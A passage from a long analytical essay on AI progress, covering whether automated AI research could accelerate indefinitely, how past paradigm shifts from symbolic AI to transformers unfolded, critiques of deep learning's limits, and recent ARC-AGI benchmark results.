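All of these estimates come from periods when researchers' compute was growing, so Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. They suggest that automated researchers could work around a shortage of compute by checking experiments for errors before running them, stopping unpromising runs early, extrapolating from small models, or working on prompts and software tools that need little training. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

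That last point doesn't help if a useful test must be a fixed fraction of a frontier run. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase effective compute equally for experiments and final training, so the number of frontier-sized tests on fixed hardware stays the same. In their model, if σ is below 1, growth can become explosive only if φ is above 1, meaning that past discoveries make new ones so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a constant number of human researchers. They consider this implausible.

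Scale dependence also inflates estimates of r, because some of the gains attributed to researchers came from applying existing inventions to larger training runs. Correcting for this with Forethought's constant-compute estimate, which nearly halves the rate of progress, would reduce an r of 1.5 to about 0.8, below the threshold. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that a higher estimate of software progress would raise r. Replacing a threefold annual gain with his best guess of tenfold roughly doubles it, since ln(10)/ln(3) is 2.1. He leans towards expecting compute to be a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something like a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year. Improvements in training data might also be less constrained by compute if their benefits depend less on scale.

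### Tasks that must wait for people or for one another

Even with abundant compute, only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models leave out this limit. He compares AI research to improving a robot factory. Today's engineers couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the project, because they have to make changes, test them and learn from the results in sequence.

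AI research has the same problem. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but they don't shorten a run, because each step depends on the one before. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and combine what they learn. Copies of an AI system can share code and results instantly, so Trammell expects a large initial improvement in coordination. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people.

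Trammell therefore considers how fast better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work together, in addition to effort and diminishing returns. If this number rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the conclusions from r still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured how fast this number rises. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined training problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

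Eth and Davidson think laboratories could also shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to build a better model. That would reduce the delay, but each generation of models would improve less in capability.

Automation may also remain incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, so cheaper AI labour on the tasks already automated eventually adds little. Faster progress then requires systems that can take over the tasks humans still do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's research agents to robots that help pick apples. The agents can quickly find the easy improvements, but their early success doesn't show that they can find the difficult ones.

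### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to accelerate with constant staff and compute. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- **The return to research.** They assume that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so this is ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
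- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point.

The last quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit of AI to engineers was still uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, well below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. But the effect per point has probably been growing.

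The threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The table repeats the calculation with a rate of 1.5-fold, which Cunningham and colleagues give as the small-scale rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' work, and with Ho's best guess of tenfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Required effect per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 3× | 1.00 | 0.15 |
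| 10× | 2.10 | 0.07 |

Anthropic's figure of 0.09 would already be above the threshold with a tenfold gain, and far below it with a 1.5-fold gain. If the true productivity gain is only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the effect is 0.04 per point and falls short of the threshold in every row. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham themselves call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

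### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's own figures show a rapid change in how its researchers work. *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that edit entire files. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year.

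OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's AI spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI evidently thinks its current use of agents is worth the experiments it gives up.

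These self-reported figures all measure activity or spending, not the value of discoveries. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the extra code may not have produced eight times as many useful results. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

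Overall progress has not visibly sped up again. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen at a roughly constant rate since September 2024, even though AI took over most of Anthropic's coding during that period. Coding may never have been the main constraint, a shortage of compute may have prevented much of the benefit, or the newest research may not yet have reached released models.

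## How one approach to AI replaces another

Measurements of compute and efficiency describe progress within deep learning, but AI researchers have changed their main approach before. They moved from hand-written rules to statistical learning, and then from earlier statistical methods to deep learning. Within deep learning, transformers later displaced recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

### From rules to statistics

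From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers built symbolic systems. They wrote down facts and decision rules so that a program could reason towards an answer in explicit steps. Learning from data was already an alternative, since Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated the perceptron, a single-layer neural network, in 1958.

Translation is a useful case because researchers have tried every approach on it. The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested a statistical method in 1949. When researchers at IBM revived the idea around 1990, they blamed its long neglect on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By then they had better machines and the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French, which a program could use to estimate how words in the two languages correspond. Statistical methods replaced rules slowly. Google Translate used a rule-based system for most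 languages until 2007, about 17 years after the revival.

It is hard to tell whether translation quality jumped when the statistical approach was introduced. BLEU, the standard automatic score, measures how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. It dates only from 2002, when the statistical approach was already well established in research.

### AlexNet and the arrival of deep learning

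The main components of deep learning existed decades before it succeeded. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the invention of backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter affects the error, to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks appeared in 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989.

Hooker mainly blames hardware for the delay. Ordinary processors of the time executed instructions one after another and fetched data from memory through a narrow channel, while neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. Most specialised AI machines of the 1980s, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's fifth-generation computer project, suited logic programming better than neural networks. Chips for neural networks followed, but they had no consumer market to pay for their development.

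Graphics processing units (GPUs) did have a market, because people bought them for video games. In the 2000s, researchers found that GPUs were very good at multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network. Hooker reports that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

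AlexNet showed publicly that a neural network could recognise images better than systems using hand-designed features. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the team's best entry, which averaged several networks, left the right label out of its five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, did so for 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's figure is slightly higher in the table, which gives the best results without extra training images.

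| Year | Lowest error | Change from previous year | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | −9% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | −36% | Deep learning (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | −29% | Deep learning |
| 2014 | 6.7% | −43% | Deep learning |
| 2015 | 3.6% | −46% | Deep learning |

The trend clearly jumped in 2012 and stayed steeper afterward than before, although a single interval is weak evidence of the earlier pace. Entrants also switched to deep networks very quickly, and most were using them by 2013.

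Hooker's explanation seems right but incomplete, since GPUs were not the only thing missing in the 1990s. Nobody then had a million labelled photographs, and AlexNet also relied on newer techniques, such as dropout, to stop such a large network from memorising its training images. Deep learning also had narrow practical uses during what Hooker calls the "lost decades". Banks were using convolutional networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, long before deep learning beat its rivals on a prominent test.

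Neural networks at first translated worse than the statistical systems they later replaced. By 2014, systems that translated phrase by phrase had led for about a decade. That year, an early neural system scored about 17 BLEU points on an English–French test, according to the lecture slides *Attention & Transformers*. A standard phrase-based system scored 33.3. A combination of five LSTM networks reached 34.8 the same year, and Google began switching its translation service to neural networks in late 2016.

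### From recurrent networks to transformers

Tatman (2018) estimates that recurrent networks then dominated language research for only about three years, from 2014 to 2017. Their step-by-step processing left much of a GPU idle during training. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent translation systems in 2014. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, removed the recurrence and kept the attention.

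The transformer scored 41.8 on the English–French test, a record for a single model, but an ensemble of Google's recurrent networks had already reached 41.2 in 2016. Most of the progress since the phrase-based systems had therefore come from improving recurrent networks. The transformer did slightly better with much less training, and its advantage grew as developers used more compute.

Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell, was working on translation software when the transformer was introduced, and he immediately thought it was obviously useful. He didn't foresee how important it would become elsewhere in machine learning. In a 2022 interview on the podcast for Stanford's CS224U course, he recalled looking back after five years and finding no changes to its core design that a researcher needed to know about, although datasets and pre-training had changed a great deal.

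### What protects the leading approach

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Symbolic AI once had this advantage because its rules were easy to write in LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn, while neural networks were awkward to build in either.

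Deep learning now has the advantage in hardware. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million over two to three years, and a chip is worth building only if it will be used for more than about three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods already in commercial use, which puts unusual ideas such as capsule networks at a disadvantage. Capsule networks were meant to help image networks cope with rotated objects and with the way parts make up a whole. Their operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for multiplying matrices.

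Software and habits matter too. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared setting and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. Many of the changes that helped came from the codebase the team used for its tests. The original design may be hard to beat, or small software details may determine which changes appear to work. Retraining people also takes time. Rush, who had built translation systems with older methods, says he struggled for a year after joining a deep learning group at Facebook in 2014.

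The cost of frontier models is another barrier to new approaches. Rush points out that developers must plan years ahead, collect the compute and build systems around it, so they avoid major changes. He describes a loop in which chip designers build for the transformer because it works, which makes alternatives harder to explore. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers could weaken this loop by writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available.

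These barriers protect deep learning much better than they protect any one architecture. GPUs that laboratories had bought for convolutional and recurrent networks ran transformers even better, so the existing investment helped the new architecture. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised hardware could hold back text diffusion, which produces a whole passage by refining it repeatedly. That example is doubtful, because text diffusion models are usually built from transformer layers and rely on the same matrix operations.

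Hooker also accepts that the evidence is limited, because it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have performed poorly on any chip.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Rush publicly bet Jonathan Frankle, who later became chief AI scientist at Databricks, that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will no longer hold "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing. *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that copies the bet, quotes these terms.

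Rush was impressed by S4, a design that carries information forward in a compressed state, somewhat like a recurrent network. He also wanted to bet that a small laboratory could find something radically new. By October 2022 he expected to lose the bet, mainly because it was expensive to try new designs at scale.

The bet could not resolve before 2027. Manifold users, who trade with play money, gave Frankle's side a 56 per cent chance in August 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On Metaculus, 16 forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of "yes" on a similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024).

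The gap may be due more to the wording than to technology. The proposition does not define "Transformer-like", and several leading developers do not publish their architectures. One trader reported Rush's view that a mixture-of-experts model counts if its experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent layers, and got no clear ruling. A different market, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, set a clearer standard. Under it, a new architecture counts as a replacement only if it differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks.

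Even if Rush won, S4 and similar designs would not be a new paradigm in the strict sense, because they are neural networks trained in the usual way. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as also betting on a new architecture, one that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs.

### How long deep learning might last

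In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander makes a rough estimate of when a larger change might come. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, which suggests another 16 years for deep learning and another nine for the transformer.

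The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at deep learning at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If its age is a, it will survive at least t more years only if that fraction is below a/(a + t), so

chance of surviving t more years = a/(a + t)

With a = 16, the chance of surviving another 16 years is one half. The chance of replacement reaches 25 per cent after a/3 years, or 5.3 years, and after 30 years it is

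1 − 16/(16 + 30) ≈ 65 per cent

For the transformer, the 25 per cent point comes after three years. Alexander uses these figures to argue that advanced AI need not be far away, even if it requires a new paradigm. He thinks the wait will be shorter than they suggest, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI systems will increasingly help them.

The result depends heavily on the start date. The table gives the chance of replacement from 2026 onwards.

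| Start of the approach | Age in 2026 | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 36% | 53% | 77% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 26% | 42% | 68% |
| Deep learning, 2010 (Alexander) | 16 | 24% | 38% | 65% |
| Convolutional networks with backpropagation, 1989 | 37 | 12% | 21% | 45% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 8% | 14% | 34% |

Alexander's date is reasonable for estimating how long deep learning will remain dominant, since only a minority of researchers were interested in it before about 2010. The later rows are more relevant to how long people will keep using multi-layer neural networks at all.

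The estimate also depends on which changes count as new paradigms. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If those count, the next paradigm has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within eight months. On the strict definition, AI has changed its main approach twice in the 70 years since the field's founding in 1956. If that rate is constant, the chance of another change is 13 per cent within 5 years and 58 per cent within 30. The 30-year figure is close to Alexander's, but the 5-year figure is about half of his. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, since Alexander's rests on the age of one paradigm and the constant-rate estimate rests on two events.

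Lindy's law also leaves out everything else we know about deep learning. People tend to ask how long an approach will last when it is prominent, so the present may not be a random moment in deep learning's life. The investment and specialised hardware behind it are reasons to expect it to last longer than the formula predicts, while the growth in research is a reason to expect it to be replaced sooner.

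"Replacement" also exaggerates what happened in the past. Deep learning is a kind of statistical learning, and it still relies on gradient-based training and large collections of examples. Symbolic methods survive in mathematical solvers, and Go programs combine search with neural networks. Recurrence has returned too, in models such as Olmo Hybrid. Ai2, the research institute that built it, found that it predicts nouns, verbs and adjectives better than a transformer does, but has almost no advantage where the text repeats an earlier passage word for word. The next major change may likewise add to deep learning instead of ending it. In that case, 65 per cent is too high for the chance that deep learning disappears within 30 years, but it might still be a fair guess for the chance of a change of comparable importance.

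### Would a new paradigm continue the trend or break it?

Alexander expects a new paradigm to begin roughly where language models stop improving, and progress to continue at the same rate. His main reason is that leading laboratories have little commercial reason to risk a large training run on something else while more compute still makes language models better. If adding compute stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying alternatives that researchers had already proposed, until one worked.

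He also thinks a new approach could reach full scale quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a laboratory could give a promising method as much compute as the best language models use.

Steven Byrnes, whose estimate of algorithmic progress since 2018 was far lower than most, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, probably in 5 to 25 years. Alexander's version of Lindy's law gives only a 37 per cent chance that deep learning will be replaced in that window, so Byrnes is relying on more than the age of the field.

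Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, that lets people learn everything from farming to rocketry without a redesign. Nobody yet knows how it works. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers compensate for its absence with vast amounts of compute and engineering.

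He therefore expects the new approach to need very little of either. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train a system to human level with a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4, or about 2×10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could do that much computation in two months. He thinks that once the approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. Before that point, hardly anyone outside the field might have heard of it.

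This last step depends on how the systems learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks imitation also limits them. A brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go from self-play. Most of the difficulty would come before it was useful, and a system that could reach human level could soon surpass it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in commercially valuable technologies are rare, but he gives examples of simple ideas that people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases.

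A long comment under the essay argues that the change would be more gradual, with weaker versions of the new approach coming first and developers combining them with language models or training them partly by imitation to get useful results sooner. It adds that a simple core idea can still take a long time to develop, since a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet reaching them took many years of research. It also cites AlphaZero as evidence against Byrnes's view, estimating that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman level in Go takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

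Past changes fit neither forecast well. Three people built AlexNet using two gaming graphics cards, and it broke the trend in image recognition, much as Byrnes would expect. But convolutional networks had already been useful for years, and getting from AlexNet to systems with broad abilities took another decade of work and a huge increase in compute. No approach in this record went from obscurity to general superiority in anything like two years. Alexander's account fits the transformer well, because the transformer inherited its predecessors' hardware and continued their progress. It fits the arrival of neural networks less well, because they started far below the old systems in translation and far above them in image recognition. His forecast of a few months of confusion also assumes that a workable alternative already exists and that laboratories could recognise it from small tests.

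Deep learning's established position would hinder a new approach more if that approach needed frontier-scale compute. The approach would have to run well on existing chips, and its proponents would have to persuade a laboratory that could afford the experiment. If it needed only ten H100s, thousands of groups could develop it without such a laboratory's support.

Much of the disagreement is over how efficient the first working version would be. If it reached human level with 2×10^22 FLOP, training with 300 times as much compute would take a cluster of 100,000 H100s less than two days, so the need for more compute would hardly slow progress. The comment's author expects early versions to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. In that case, the new approach would first succeed in very large training runs, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on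 a gaming GPU, and these early systems could already automate much of AI research.

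## Whether deep learning has limits that more scale cannot remove

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

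The answers are hard to interpret because "current approaches" could mean larger language models or everything developers now combine with them. Someone who expects a better architecture and someone who expects neural networks to disappear could both have chosen "unlikely". The best-known critics are more specific, arguing that today's systems cannot learn properly from experience, lack a model of the physical world, fail at problems unlike their training data, or gain too little from extra size.

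### Learning from experience

Language models learn mainly from what people have already written. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argue that this limits what the models can achieve. They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. They add that this data does not contain new theorems or technologies for a model to imitate.

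Silver and Sutton see a similar problem in human feedback. If an expert scores an AI system's cake recipes by reading them, training favours recipes that look good to the expert, and the system can't learn that a recipe the expert underrates is better. If people bake the cakes and report how they taste, the score reflects the result. Silver and Sutton call such signals grounded rewards.

They would build agents that learn continuously for months or years. They suggest letting users steer such an agent through a neural network that turns a goal into a reward. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into one number. The agent would learn by trial and error to raise that number. If the reward led it to do the wrong things, the user's ratings would correct the reward. The agent would also learn to predict the effects of its actions, so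 it could compare plans before acting. Sutton's lecture slides go further and define knowledge as the ability to predict experience.

Their best evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, which Silver helped build, discovered new strategies in chess and Go without studying human games.

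In both cases, a computer can check each attempt almost immediately. If each attempt took a day, as a laboratory experiment might, 1,000 agents working in parallel would need 274 years to make 100 million attempts. More computing power would not shorten the experiments, so the agents would need accurate simulations or a way to learn from far fewer attempts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from simulated tasks to open-ended problems, and that training on human data offered a way to avoid this limitation.

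People learn from much less practice than deep learning systems do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of learners with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's autonomous cars. At 30 miles an hour, driving that far would take about 130,000 times as long as the learner's 50 hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since a learner driver has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo may not have needed all those miles. But nobody has explained the whole gap with these two factors.

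A language model's parameters also normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't permanently learn from its work. Continuing to train a network can make it worse at learning new tasks. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on 2,000 image-recognition tasks in sequence. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about the level of a simple linear model. Randomly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units kept the networks able to learn. This method changes the training algorithm but still uses a neural network.

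Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, also thinks the next advances require new ideas. According to Transformer, he describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". *Is AI progress slowing down?* notes that he told Reuters much the same in 2024 but placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. He has not published the method he wants to use at his company, Safe Superintelligence, so outsiders cannot test his view.

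Developers of language models have partly answered this objection. They now use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and models can use notes and earlier text in a conversation without changing their parameters. Neither amounts to continuous learning when success is hard to define. Silver and Sutton's proposal would go beyond current language models but still use deep learning. They write that today's technology already provides a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms.

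### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. In a September 2026 lecture in Paris, he said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He wants systems that learn how the world behaves and predict the consequences of their actions.

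One of his earlier arguments was mathematical. Suppose every token has a chance e of sending an answer irrecoverably wrong. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

(1 − e)^n

If a language model has a 1 per cent chance of error on each token, its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error is about 0.004 per cent, assuming that errors are independent and the model can't correct them. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and do better with longer reasoning, because they can check intermediate steps and abandon mistakes. This calculation therefore does not establish a limit on language models in general, although long tasks still give them more opportunities to fail.

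LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A version that learns from video works as follows:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns part of a video into a list of numbers that describes the scene.
2. Another encoder turns a missing or later part of the video into a similar list.
3. A third network, the predictor, estimates the second list from the first. In a version for robots, it also receives the robot's planned action.
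4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the predicted list and the actual one.

Predicting a description instead of every pixel lets the system ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never appears. Many such predictions produce a blurred image. A JEPA encoder can leave unpredictable pixels out of its description and still keep the position of a car.

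The prediction error is trivially zero if the encoders output the same numbers for every scene, so developers have to prevent this. In one method, the second encoder is a slowly updated copy of the first, and training does not directly adjust it to reduce the prediction error.

A robot can use the trained system to plan. It encodes an image of the goal, uses the predictor to test many possible sequences of actions, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It then performs the first action, observes what happened and plans again.

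Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2. After training on more than a million hours of video, the system needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to plan robot movements. Meta reported that robots using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. The tasks were short. The result also doesn't demonstrate learning from little data overall, because a million hours of video is more than a century of footage. LeCun's proposal replaces the prediction of words but keeps deep learning and, so far, the transformer, which makes up most of V-JEPA 2.

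Critics reply that language models can learn models of the world too. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model received neither the rules nor an image of the board, yet its internal activity represented the board position. Researchers later trained transformers on driving directions in New York City. The models gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by their internal representations included impossible routes.

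Both results can be true because accurate prediction doesn't require an accurate model of everything. Training on ordinary routes may not require a system to represent every street correctly, so it can fail when a road closes. The New York result supports LeCun's concern about prediction without understanding, but JEPA could have the same weakness if its training rewards only typical predictions.

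Generative world models, which produce the images themselves, have their own problems. Google's Genie 3 creates interactive scenes from text, but an agent can use them for only a few minutes and can do little besides move around. World Labs, a start-up led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wrote that both Genie 3 and its own video generator reproduce what a viewer would see but lack a deeper understanding of the physics. Oliver Cameron, the chief executive of Odyssey, another world-model company, compares current general-purpose systems to GPT-2. These systems will need much more data to improve, and companies are already paying people to film themselves doing household chores.

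### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a former Google researcher, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. He objects to measuring it by how many tasks a system can perform. By his definition, a program that has practised a million similar puzzles may be less intelligent than a person who solves one after seeing three examples.

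Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the examples and then runs that program on a new case. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. If a programming language has 100 operations, there are 100^5, or 10 billion, programs that use five operations in sequence. A neural network that narrows each choice to the five most plausible operations would leave only 5^5, or 3,125, programs to test. Chollet co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to develop this combination of program synthesis and neural networks. The approach moves part of the reasoning outside deep learning but still relies on neural networks to guide the search.

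Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also expects advanced AI to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he discussed a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. All the training numbers were even, so their last digit was always 0. When the network received an odd number, it still made the last digit 0. A person would probably have inferred the rule "copy the input", but training on more even numbers would not have helped the network infer it.

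The example shows a real weakness, but a different network can avoid it. A network that applies the same operation to every digit can learn from the other positions how to copy a 1, and then copy a 1 in the last position too. The failure therefore depends on the architecture and the training examples, and doesn't apply to neural networks in general.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who founded Unreasonable Labs, makes a related argument, comparing a language model to a net that always has holes, however densely developers weave it. His company combines language models with a graph of concepts that can change after training. In an early demonstration, the system designed a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to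 them, though neither was an expert. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so the demonstration gives little evidence that the system can invent what a language model alone cannot.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet created ARC-AGI to measure how well people and machines solve unfamiliar problems. In the first version, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to another grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since released two harder versions.

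| Version | What it was meant to test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a new rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combining rules and applying them in context | Under 5% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring unfamiliar games and working out their goals | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% on the standard harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

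Larger language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 at first. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024, four years after GPT-3 scored zero, despite an enormous increase in training compute. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much inference compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public training set, but the test puzzles were different.

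This record supports Chollet's claim that enlarging the pre-trained models of the time was not enough to solve such puzzles. It contradicts the stronger claim that solving them would require a new paradigm. Chollet suggested that o3 might in effect be searching for programs written in ordinary language, with a neural network guiding the search. If so, his preferred method had partly succeeded, but a trained language model carried it out without a separate symbolic system.

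ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning from experience. Players receive no instructions and have to explore each game to find out what their actions do and how to win. People can solve all the games. The scoring rule ARC Prize published at launch based a system's score on each completed level on the number of actions a human player took, divided by the number the system took, and then squared. A system that took twice as many actions as the person would score 25 per cent on that level, and one that took ten times as many would score 1 per cent. A system can therefore get a very low score either by failing levels or by completing them with many more actions than a person.

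Scores measured by ARC Prize rose quickly, from 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra's score could mean that it completed every level with about 1.26 times as many actions as the human reference (1/1.26² is about 0.63), or that it played most levels efficiently and failed the rest.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation also reported a score of 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same day. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that gives the model what appears on the screen, passes its actions to the game and manages the record of earlier play. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, while the second harness used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's context.

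The 37-point gap means that how a system retains and organises information can matter greatly in long tasks. The 62.7 per cent figure is fairer for comparing models. The 99.9 per cent result is relevant too when judging whether a complete system built around a deep learning model can master these games, because people also rely on memory when they play. That result is strong evidence against the claim that such systems cannot adapt to unfamiliar rules at all.

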